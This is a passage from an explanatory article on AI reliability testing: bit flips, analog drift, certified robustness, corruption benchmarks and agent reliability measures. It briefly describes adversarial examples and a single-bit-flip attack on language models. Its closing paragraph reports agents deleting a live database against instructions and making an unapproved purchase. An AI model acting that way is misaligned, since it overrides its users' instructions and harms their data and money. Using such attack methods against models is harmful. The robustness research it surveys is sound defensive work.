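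A fault's immediate effect does not reliably predict its lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small language models. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words a model attends to barely changed the model's immediate error, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Faults elsewhere in the forward calculation caused larger jumps in error that mostly faded. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating the latest training step after detecting a harmful update could largely undo the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

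### One flipped bit in a weight

A fault can also change a finished model's stored weights. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The weight 0.0234375 is 1.5 × 2^(−6). The format adds 127 to the exponent, so it stores −6 as 121, or 01111001 in binary. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 on the right, flipping bit *j* multiplies the weight by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if it was 1. Some of the possible results are:

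| Bit flipped | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.02356 | 0.5% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.01563 | One third smaller |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0.01172 | Half as large |
| Exponent bit 2 | 0.375 | 16 times as large |
| Exponent bit 7 | 8 × 10^36 | 2^128 times as large |

Suppose a layer adds 4,096 products of weights about this size and inputs of about 1, with random signs. A typical sum is about 1.5. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of one weight changes the sum by 0.00012, but near 1.5 bfloat16 can represent only values 0.0078 apart, so rounding removes the change about 63 times out of 64. Flipping exponent bit 2 changes the sum by 0.35, which may or may not affect the network's output. Flipping exponent bit 7 makes one product so large that the other 4,095 no longer affect the sum, and the calculation may soon exceed the largest number the format can hold.

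Most weights are smaller than 2, and in all of these exponent bit 7 is 0. A random flip has about a one in 16 chance of hitting this bit, the most dangerous one. Real faults are not random, however. In Alibaba's processors, flips in floating-point results occurred mostly in the fraction, and 99.9 per cent of the errors in 64-bit numbers were smaller than 0.02 per cent. Bfloat16 has far fewer fraction bits, so a flip in its fraction does more harm. Memory in data centres stores extra check bits that can correct a single flip, but they don't protect against a wrong calculation.

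The damage from random bit flips can depend heavily on which bits flip. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model with 8-bit integer weights in 500 trials, each flipping a different random selection of 3 in every 10,000 weight bits, or about 200,000. Most of the damaged models predicted text almost normally, but 26 failed catastrophically. In representative cases, the paper traced the failure to individual bits that could cause it alone. If every failure had such a cause, the failure rate would imply about 180 of these bits among the model's roughly 680 million.

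An attacker can look for damaging bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit made several language models perform worse than random guessing. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would miss it. Measuring accuracy is not enough either, because *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that a drop in accuracy did not fully describe how a flip affected a model's answers.

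### Memory whose weights drift

A weight in digital memory stays exactly the same unless a bit flips, but a weight in analog memory can drift. Analog memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny cell, which is how easily the cell lets current through. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell is the product of input and weight. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the memory itself performs a layer's multiplications and additions.

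In phase-change memory, each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. The glassy part slowly settles into a more stable structure, and the conductance falls. The usual model is a power law,

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G(t₀) is the conductance at time t₀ after programming and ν is the drift coefficient. If ν is 0.05 and the first measurement comes one minute after programming, the cell loses 30 per cent of its conductance in a day and 48 per cent in a year. With a ν of 0.01 it loses 12 per cent in a year.

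Cells lose different fractions of their conductance, so the chip cannot fully correct for drift by multiplying its outputs by a single factor. After a year, a cell with a ν of 0.04 retains 59 per cent of its conductance and one with 0.06 retains 45 per cent. A correction that suits the average cell leaves the first weight 14 per cent too large and the second 12 per cent too small. Better cells can reduce the drift itself. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports much weaker drift in "projected" cells, where a conducting layer lets current bypass the glassy material.

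Engineers can also train the network to tolerate the hardware. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) kept the main weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, fixed and trained a small set of additional weights under simulated hardware noise. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 38 to 71 per cent, but the gap between the analog model and a digital version shrank by only about 15 points, so more than half of the gain probably came from practice at the task. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) also trained additional weights on simulated analog hardware. Its method accumulated small weight changes until they were large enough for the cells to store, and reshaped the inputs to reduce errors.

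In 2025 Büchel and colleagues trained two whole language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to withstand analog noise. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a method that avoids such retraining. Under noise matched to the 2025 work, the method raised Phi-3-mini's score from 76.5 to 78.4 per cent and Llama-3.2-1B's from 38.2 to 42.8 per cent. This comparison included errors made while programming the cells but not later drift. A test of image classifiers did include drift, with accuracy evaluated one day after programming. With a ν of 0.05, cells would by then have lost well over half the conductance they lose in a year.

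## What is the margin of a neural network?

The operating margin of a supply line was the largest change in its voltage at which its circuits still worked. A neural network has two quantities that resemble it. The classification margin is the gap between the network's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong answer. The robustness radius is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the network's answer. The radius is the closer equivalent, because it measures how large a disturbance must be to cause a failure. But the classification margin is much easier to obtain, because the network computes its scores every time it runs. Researchers have therefore tried to work out the radius from the classification margin.

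### Score and distance

The two quantities differ even in a classifier with only two inputs. Suppose it computes

score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Its weights are *w* = (3, 4) and its constant is *b* = −5. With only two possible answers, the score itself serves as the margin. At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The answer changes at the line where the score is zero, and the distance from the point to that line is the score divided by the length of *w*:

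8 / √(3² + 4²) = 8/5 = 1.6.

Doubling *w* and *b* raises the score to 16, but it also doubles the length of *w* to 10, so the distance is still 1.6. The doubled classifier gives the same answer as the original for every input, so it is no more robust, even though its margin is twice as large.

The distance to the boundary also depends on the direction of the disturbance. The shortest path runs along *w*, from (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28), a distance of 1.6. If only the first input changes, it must move by 2.67 to reach the boundary, and if only the second changes, it must move by 2. A move in the direction (4, −3) runs parallel to the boundary and never changes the answer. The robustness radius is the smallest distance in any direction, so someone who tested the inputs one at a time would get 2 instead of 1.6 and overestimate it by a quarter.

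No such simple formula gives the distance for a deep network, but there is a lower bound. It depends on the Lipschitz constant *L*, the greatest rate at which the network's scores can change as its input moves. If the size of a change is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers), then

radius ≥ margin / (√2 × L).

The factor of √2 accounts for one score falling while another rises. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relationship to guarantee a radius for existing networks and to train networks with larger guaranteed radii. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate.

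The bound is often much smaller than the true radius, because the exact value of *L* is hard to compute for a large network. It is easier to multiply the constants of the layers, but this assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then a hundredth of what the true constant would give. In a network with dozens of layers, the overestimates multiply.

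*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the margin alone is badly misleading. ResNet-56, a standard image network, classified a small picture with a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by only about 0.07 in a damaging direction reduced that margin to zero. A second network, whose layers could not stretch distances at all, had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34 when *L* is 1. Its margin was thirty times smaller than ResNet-56's, but changing its answer would take a change to the picture at least three times as large.

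### The worst direction

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Two research groups independently described such inputs in 2013 and 2014. To make one, an attacker calculates how each number in the input affects the network's scores, then changes every number a little in the direction that favors a wrong answer. These tiny effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

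A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 1 or −1, an attacker can change the score by 3.07 by changing every number by 0.001. Random changes of the same size typically change the score by 0.055, because the sum of *d* random signs is usually about √*d*. Random noise therefore has to be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case disturbance to change the answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the theory from linear classifiers to curved boundaries. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi found that distance to the boundary accurately predicted how much noise real image networks tolerate.

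In the ResNet-56 example, a disturbance of length 0.07, spread evenly over the picture, changes each number by about a third of one brightness step out of 255, which nobody could see. Random noise with a length of about 3.9, or 18 brightness steps per number, would change the answer only about one time in six if the boundary were flat. With random noise five times as long as the original disturbance, the component towards the boundary would have to be eleven standard deviations from its average to change the answer, so no practical number of random trials would find the weakness.

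But the worst case matters most where somebody is trying to cause an error. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that small adversarial changes rarely occur by chance. Whirlwind's engineers had no opponent, and they chose to disturb the machine in a direction that roughly imitated ageing.

A successful attack shows that the radius is no larger than the change it used, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the radius is larger, because a better attack may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had broken many defences that at first seemed to work. Exact methods, which either find a harmful change within a given distance or prove that none exists, had not yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals.

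### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided having to analyse the network's layers. Their method, randomized smoothing, needs only the network's answers, so it works with a network of any size or design. Others had proposed the idea earlier, but with weaker guarantees. The procedure for one input is as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and make many copies of the input. To every number in each copy, add a separate random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
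2. Run the network on all the copies and count its answers. The most frequent answer, A, becomes the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the counts, calculate a safe lower limit *pA* for the probability of A and a safe upper limit *pB* for the probability of any other answer.
4. Calculate the radius as R = (σ/2) × (z(*pA*) − z(*pB*)), where z is the inverse normal function. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33 because 99 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its average.

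With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider the least favourable network that would give the same counts. If A wins 99 per cent of the noisy copies, that network has a flat boundary at right angles to the disturbance. The boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the input for exactly 1 per cent of the copies to land beyond it, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. If the input moves by less than that, more than half of the copies still land on A's side. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

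Large radii need many copies, because *pA* must be set low enough to allow for chance in the sample. If all the copies get the same answer, σ is 0.5 and the required confidence is 99.9 per cent, then 100 copies support a radius of 0.75, 10,000 support 1.60 and 100,000 support 1.91. With 100,000 copies, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) gives the time for 50,000 photographs as more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast.

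The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including ones that nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies a network this way and then runs it without the noise and voting has no guarantee. The stated radius also has a small chance of being too large, 0.1 per cent in the main experiments.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A confidently wrong answer can have a large radius, and a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends reading certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answer is both correct and certified at a given radius, together with ordinary accuracy.

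### How far certification has come

Noise makes pictures harder to classify, so smoothing lowers accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reduced this loss by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that normally generates pictures, before using an ordinary classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the classifier on cases where the diffusion model had misjudged the noise badly.

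The main alternative is to build a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, did this with up to two billion weights, using layers that keep the distances between inputs from growing. One run of such a network gives both the answer and a certificate that doesn't depend on chance. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has developed as follows, with ordinary accuracy in brackets where available:

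| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, smoothing | 71% | | |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |
| Hu and colleagues, known Lipschitz constant | | 22.4% (41.0%) | |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so their figure of 64 per cent has a standard error of about five points. The rise from 71 to 74 per cent at radius 0.5 could therefore be chance, but the rise from 37 to 64 per cent at radius 1 is too large for that. These radii are small. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by the full brightness range, but spread evenly over 1,000 pixels, it alters each by only 8 steps out of 255.

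Certificates based on Lipschitz constants do not extend easily to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, and a product's rate of change has no upper limit, just as the curve *x*² keeps getting steeper. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Smoothing avoids this problem for images, but text consists of separate words, which can't be changed slightly by adding normally distributed noise.

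For text, one possible disturbance is replacing words with synonyms, and *CluCERT* (2025) describes a way to certify a language model's answer against it. Certifying a long generated text is harder, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains for tampered training data. Changing one word alters the probabilities of all the words after it, and a different wording may be just as acceptable, so a changed answer is not necessarily a failure.

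A bug in the certifying program can make a certificate wrong even if the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one such program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance. They also warn that a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a certified radius.

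### Do margins predict accuracy on new data?

The Whirlwind engineers used shrinking voltage margins to anticipate failures. Researchers have looked for measurements on a trained network that would similarly predict its generalization gap, the difference between its accuracy on its training data and on new data. They have studied margins and sharpness, which is how much the network's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises when its weights change slightly. The idea is that a network whose loss stays low over a broad, flat region of weights should also perform well on data slightly different from its training examples.

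*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reported a very strong correlation between the generalization gap and a measure based on training examples' distances from the decision boundary, using two collections of small pictures. The method measured these distances at several layers and adjusted them for scale, and it worked better with the whole distribution of distances than with the smallest one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) then compared over 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. Some sharpness measures did well, while several others failed unexpectedly.

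The averages concealed failures in individual settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. This standard is severe, since a single bad setting is enough to fail it, and on one of the two image datasets some measures were quite reliable in 90 per cent of settings. But a developer with one network to release would not know whether its setting was among the other 10 per cent.

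Sharpness also has a scaling problem, much like that of the doubled linear classifier. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that in many networks one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any answer. Suppose a network with weights *a* and *b* outputs *a* × *b* × *x* for positive inputs *x*. If *a*, *b* and *x* are all 1, raising *a* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. After rescaling to *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10, the network gives the same answers, but raising *a* by 0.1 now raises the output by 1, ten times as much as before.

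Later measures of sharpness corrected for rescaling, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reported that, in several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. A possible explanation is that a tighter decision boundary could make a network sharper even when it classified new data perfectly, as *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in artificial tasks. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025), however, derived a different measure of flatness that estimates the gap between a network's error on training data and on new data, provided that the network's confidence matches its accuracy and certain other conditions hold.

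Measures that use the margin can also be unreliable guides to a network's error on new data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a measure of the total strength of a network's weights, both alone and divided by the margin. In one experiment they changed only the training algorithm. The undivided measure fell from roughly 100,000 for the smallest training set to near 0.1, while the network's error on new data barely changed. The version divided by the margin also varied widely.

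Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether such measures could identify networks that cope with degraded pictures. Measures of sharpness and of sensitivity to the input were among the best, but the ranking depended on the network's design and the kind of test, and success on clean pictures did not ensure success on degraded ones. A small gap between accuracy in training and accuracy on new pictures can also mislead. A network that scores 60 per cent in training and 58 on new pictures has a smaller gap than one that scores 99 and 90, but it is worse. These measures may help a developer choose between similar networks, but none provides a danger point like the 12 volts on line 268's record sheet.

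### Many directions and no agreed limit

Whirlwind's engineers could raise or lower one voltage in each of about 200 sections. A circuit that worked 40 volts from normal could usually be trusted at 20, so two trials, one in each direction, covered a whole line. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, raising or lowering each by a fixed amount gives 2^3072 combinations, a number with 925 digits. A network also has a different radius for each picture, while line 268 had a single record sheet.

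The engineers could find a suitable excursion by experiment, since sound circuits tolerated larger excursions than worn ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result of testing a network's robustness depends substantially on how the tester measures distance and how large a change the test allows. Even specialists in image certification use different conventions. According to Hu and colleagues, work on Lipschitz networks usually reports a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, while work on smoothing usually reports a radius of 1.

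Neither figure comes from a measurement of what happens in use. If neighbouring pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph typically differ by 5 per cent of full brightness, moving the whole photograph one pixel sideways is a change of length 19. Nobody would notice this change, but it is far larger than any radius in the table.

In at least one case, however, the size of the disturbance is known. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and, in its most predictable setting, picks the highest. Operators usually process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so that rounding shifts the scores slightly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Of its 32,640 choices, 62 changed,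 all among the 1,405 in which the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Because the disturbance acts directly on the scores, the gap between them works like an operating margin.

The typical size of the disturbance depended on the number format, but hardly on the text or the number of requests. On one type of chip, 320 choices changed in bfloat16, 45 in a finer 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format. The researchers could therefore calculate a target margin, twice the size that 99.9 per cent of the disturbances stayed below, and train models to keep their two highest scores at least that far apart. On mathematics problems, this training reduced the number of changed tokens by 35 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The share of answers that differed anywhere fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. Close choices became rarer but still occurred, and the choices that still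 changed had the same typical gap as before.

A test that uses only one text length could also miss this disturbance. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of 384 tokens, processing 8 or 16 requests together changed the score gap in more than half of the choices. At 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap in any choice.

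## Do tests that disturb the input predict failures in use?

Whirlwind's engineers could act on line 268's shrinking margin because a circuit that fails at smaller and smaller voltage excursions will eventually fail at normal voltage. A perturbation test, which disturbs a model slightly and checks whether its behaviour changes, predicts failures only if the models or inputs that fail the test later fail in use more often than those that pass.

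Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to a model, each in two wordings, and the model contradicts itself on 100 of them. Users later ask the same 1,000 questions, and the model gets 80 wrong. With invented counts, the results might be:

| | Wrong in use | Right in use | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| Passed the test | 45 | 855 | 5% |

Here a question that failed the test is seven times as likely to produce an error in use as one that passed. The test still missed 45 of the 80 errors, and 65 of its 100 warnings were false alarms. If instead 8 of the errors had come from questions that failed and 72 from questions that passed, both groups would have had an error rate of 8 per cent. The test would have found the same 100 contradictions, but its results would not have helped predict errors.

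SEAC's heater test provides figures for a similar table with real tubes. Of the rejected tubes, 26 failed the test, and 21 of those (81 per cent) were too weak for their circuits. Another 16 passed, but 11 of those (69 per cent) were also too weak. With so few tubes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

People seldom complete such a table, because they act on the test results. Whirlwind's staff replaced the two tubes on line 268 and never learned how long the old ones would have lasted. A developer who retrains a model after a bad result likewise never sees how the old version would have performed. Detecting differences in rare failures also requires large samples. If questions that fail a test go wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and the others 0.1 per cent, a study needs about 23,000 questions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

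Researchers have therefore mostly studied a substitute question, whether models that perform well on artificially altered inputs also perform well under natural distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

### Corrupted pictures and natural ones

ImageNet-C was for a long time the standard artificial test for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's test pictures. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital damage (such as pixelation and heavy compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 corrupted versions.

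To score a network on one type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates at the five levels and divided the result by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The final score is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 77 per cent, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean pictures it made only 55 per cent as many, so much of its advantage disappeared once the pictures were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on their test to indicate general robustness.

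Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation with 204 models and 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test set. Every model did worse on the new photographs, but its accuracy on the original set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. The useful question was therefore whether disturbance tests could improve that prediction.

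To find out, Taori and colleagues subtracted each model's expected accuracy from its actual accuracy and called the difference "effective robustness". If models that score 80 per cent on the old pictures typically score 70 on the new ones, a model that scores 80 and 73 has an effective robustness of 3 points. They then calculated the same difference for the artificial tests and compared the two. For image corruptions, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between models. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05, which is practically zero.

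There were exceptions. Performance under some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance under natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did, but training a network on those corruptions did not give it much effective robustness. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were unusually steady across neighbouring frames of a video. On one set of videos, their accuracy on the worst frame was 6.7 points higher than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still did worse there than comparable networks without it.

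Later work has partly confirmed and partly qualified this result. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and captions from the web. The CLIP models were the most robust on natural shifts but showed no improvement over standard networks on ImageNet-C, so someone choosing a model by its ImageNet-C score would have overlooked them.

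Choosing more varied corruptions helps somewhat. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by whether training on one also protected a network against another. They then drew random sets of six corruptions and correlated networks' drop in accuracy on each set with their drop on photographs of everyday objects taken from odd angles. The average correlation was 0.70 when the six corruptions came from two categories and 0.76 when they came from all six. These figures are not comparable with 0.24, because they are based on the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

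The most favourable result comes from street scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared scores on artificially corrupted pictures with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
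|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so a tester who picked the corruption named after the real condition would have picked the worse predictor. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. However, they did not control for ordinary accuracy, so part of the 0.76 may only reflect that good networks do well on everything.

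Newer data suggest that this effect can be large. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about two sets of videos. One set had twelve kinds of artificial corruption, and the other showed real driving at night or in rain, snow or fog. For the 23 models tested on both, the correlation between the published scores on the two sets is 0.87. But scores on the first set before corruption predict performance in real bad conditions just as well, with a correlation of 0.88. The corruptions lowered every model's accuracy by 8 to 11 points but did not improve the overall prediction.

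Tests that disturb the input artificially could also mislead in a close comparison. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, beat the similar-sized Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3 to 7 points in all four artificial driving conditions but lost to it by 5 to 7 points in all four real ones. He et al. point out that the two sets used different scenes and questions, so more than the weather had changed. Other conditions also change whenever a model moves from the laboratory into use.

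*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a comparison of driving models, treats a change in the models' ranking as evidence that corrupted tests measure something clean scores do not. When it added simulated snow to the input of 11 models, 17 of the 55 pairs changed order. The new ranking could reflect how the models would drive in a snowstorm or a peculiarity of how the program draws snow, and only results from real snow would show which.

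ImageNet-C has become a weaker test for models trained on pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C throughout a large web-collected training set, so these distortions are familiar inputs for models trained on such data. Scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off. The team therefore designed six harsher distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures. These separate models well, and the best models match or beat the best human observers on them. But the team chose distortions that hardly ever occur, even on the web, so there is less reason to expect them to predict everyday failures.

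### Rewording and repeating a question

Because a sentence can't be blurred, testers of language models reword a question, change its format (for instance, by writing a date differently or reordering a list) or ask it again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes consistency (whether the same task gives the same outcome each time) from robustness (how performance changes when the wording, format or tools change). Repeating a question can reveal a fault because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even when they don't, rounding can change which of two nearly tied words they choose.

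In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined rewording and repetition to test 18 models. The 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers put each question to each model six times and calculated the chance that four of the six answers, chosen at random, would all be right. A question answered correctly five times scores 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the scores of a family's four questions gives the chance that all 16 chosen answers are right.

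The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Weaker models fell much further:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
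| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question repeatedly revealed almost nothing, because its answers were nearly always all correct or all incorrect. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

Most of the drop in the last column comes from requiring a model to pass four questions instead of one, though it looks like sensitivity to wording. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 93.8 per cent of questions four times in a row, so it would pass four unrelated questions about 77 per cent of the time. It passed 80.5 per cent of the families of four related questions, which is only slightly better. In most of the families where a leading model failed at all, it failed just one of the four versions.

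Kelly and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between versions of a question for the leading models, and conclude that failing one version only weakly predicts failing another. The signal looks more useful in the two-by-two table. A model that fails 6 per cent of questions will fail another version 14 to 25 per cent of the time after failing one, compared with about 5 per cent after passing. A failure is therefore a fair warning about similar questions, but a pass lowers the risk only from 6 per cent to about 5. Unlike a circuit's pass at a wide excursion, a correct answer to one wording gives little assurance about another.

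A model's failures were easier to predict from other models' failures. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 failed answers, and the other three had 11 in total. The researchers had checked that family for ambiguity. When several companies' models fail on the same wording, a developer can learn about its own model's likely weaknesses from a competitor's failures.

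These percentages do not show how often the models fail in use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had already got wrong, although 16 of the 18 models in the final test were released after question collection ended. They started from social-media posts about absurd mistakes that models had made in real use, but people share mistakes because they are funny, so a common but dull error may never appear. The results also do not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human volunteers got 91 per cent of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the variants.

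Test results also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5 per cent of the families on mathematics and symbol handling at high reasoning effort, but only 55 per cent at low effort. On families about the content of pictures, its pass rate fell only from 70 to 67 per cent. An operator who lowers the effort to save money can no longer rely on results obtained at high effort.

### Agents that take many steps

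An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. An error at one step can cause errors in all the later steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of how reliably agents behave. They tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

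Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions and also received five rewordings of the instructions. In other runs, the researchers gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, or changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. For each disturbance, they divided the agent's accuracy with the disturbance by its normal accuracy. An agent that completes 80 per cent of tasks normally and 60 per cent with failing tools scores 0.75.

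Their measure of consistency for a single task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also equals 1 if all five fail, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. An operator can plan around an agent that always fails at refunds more easily than around one that fails at a random fifth of them.

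Across two years of new models, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Most agents still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between agents. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can do a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

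Rabanser and colleagues cite three incidents as evidence that such measures matter in practice. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. None of these products was among the systems tested, so the incidents cannot show whether low scores would have predicted these failures, or how many agents with equally low scores never caused an incident.

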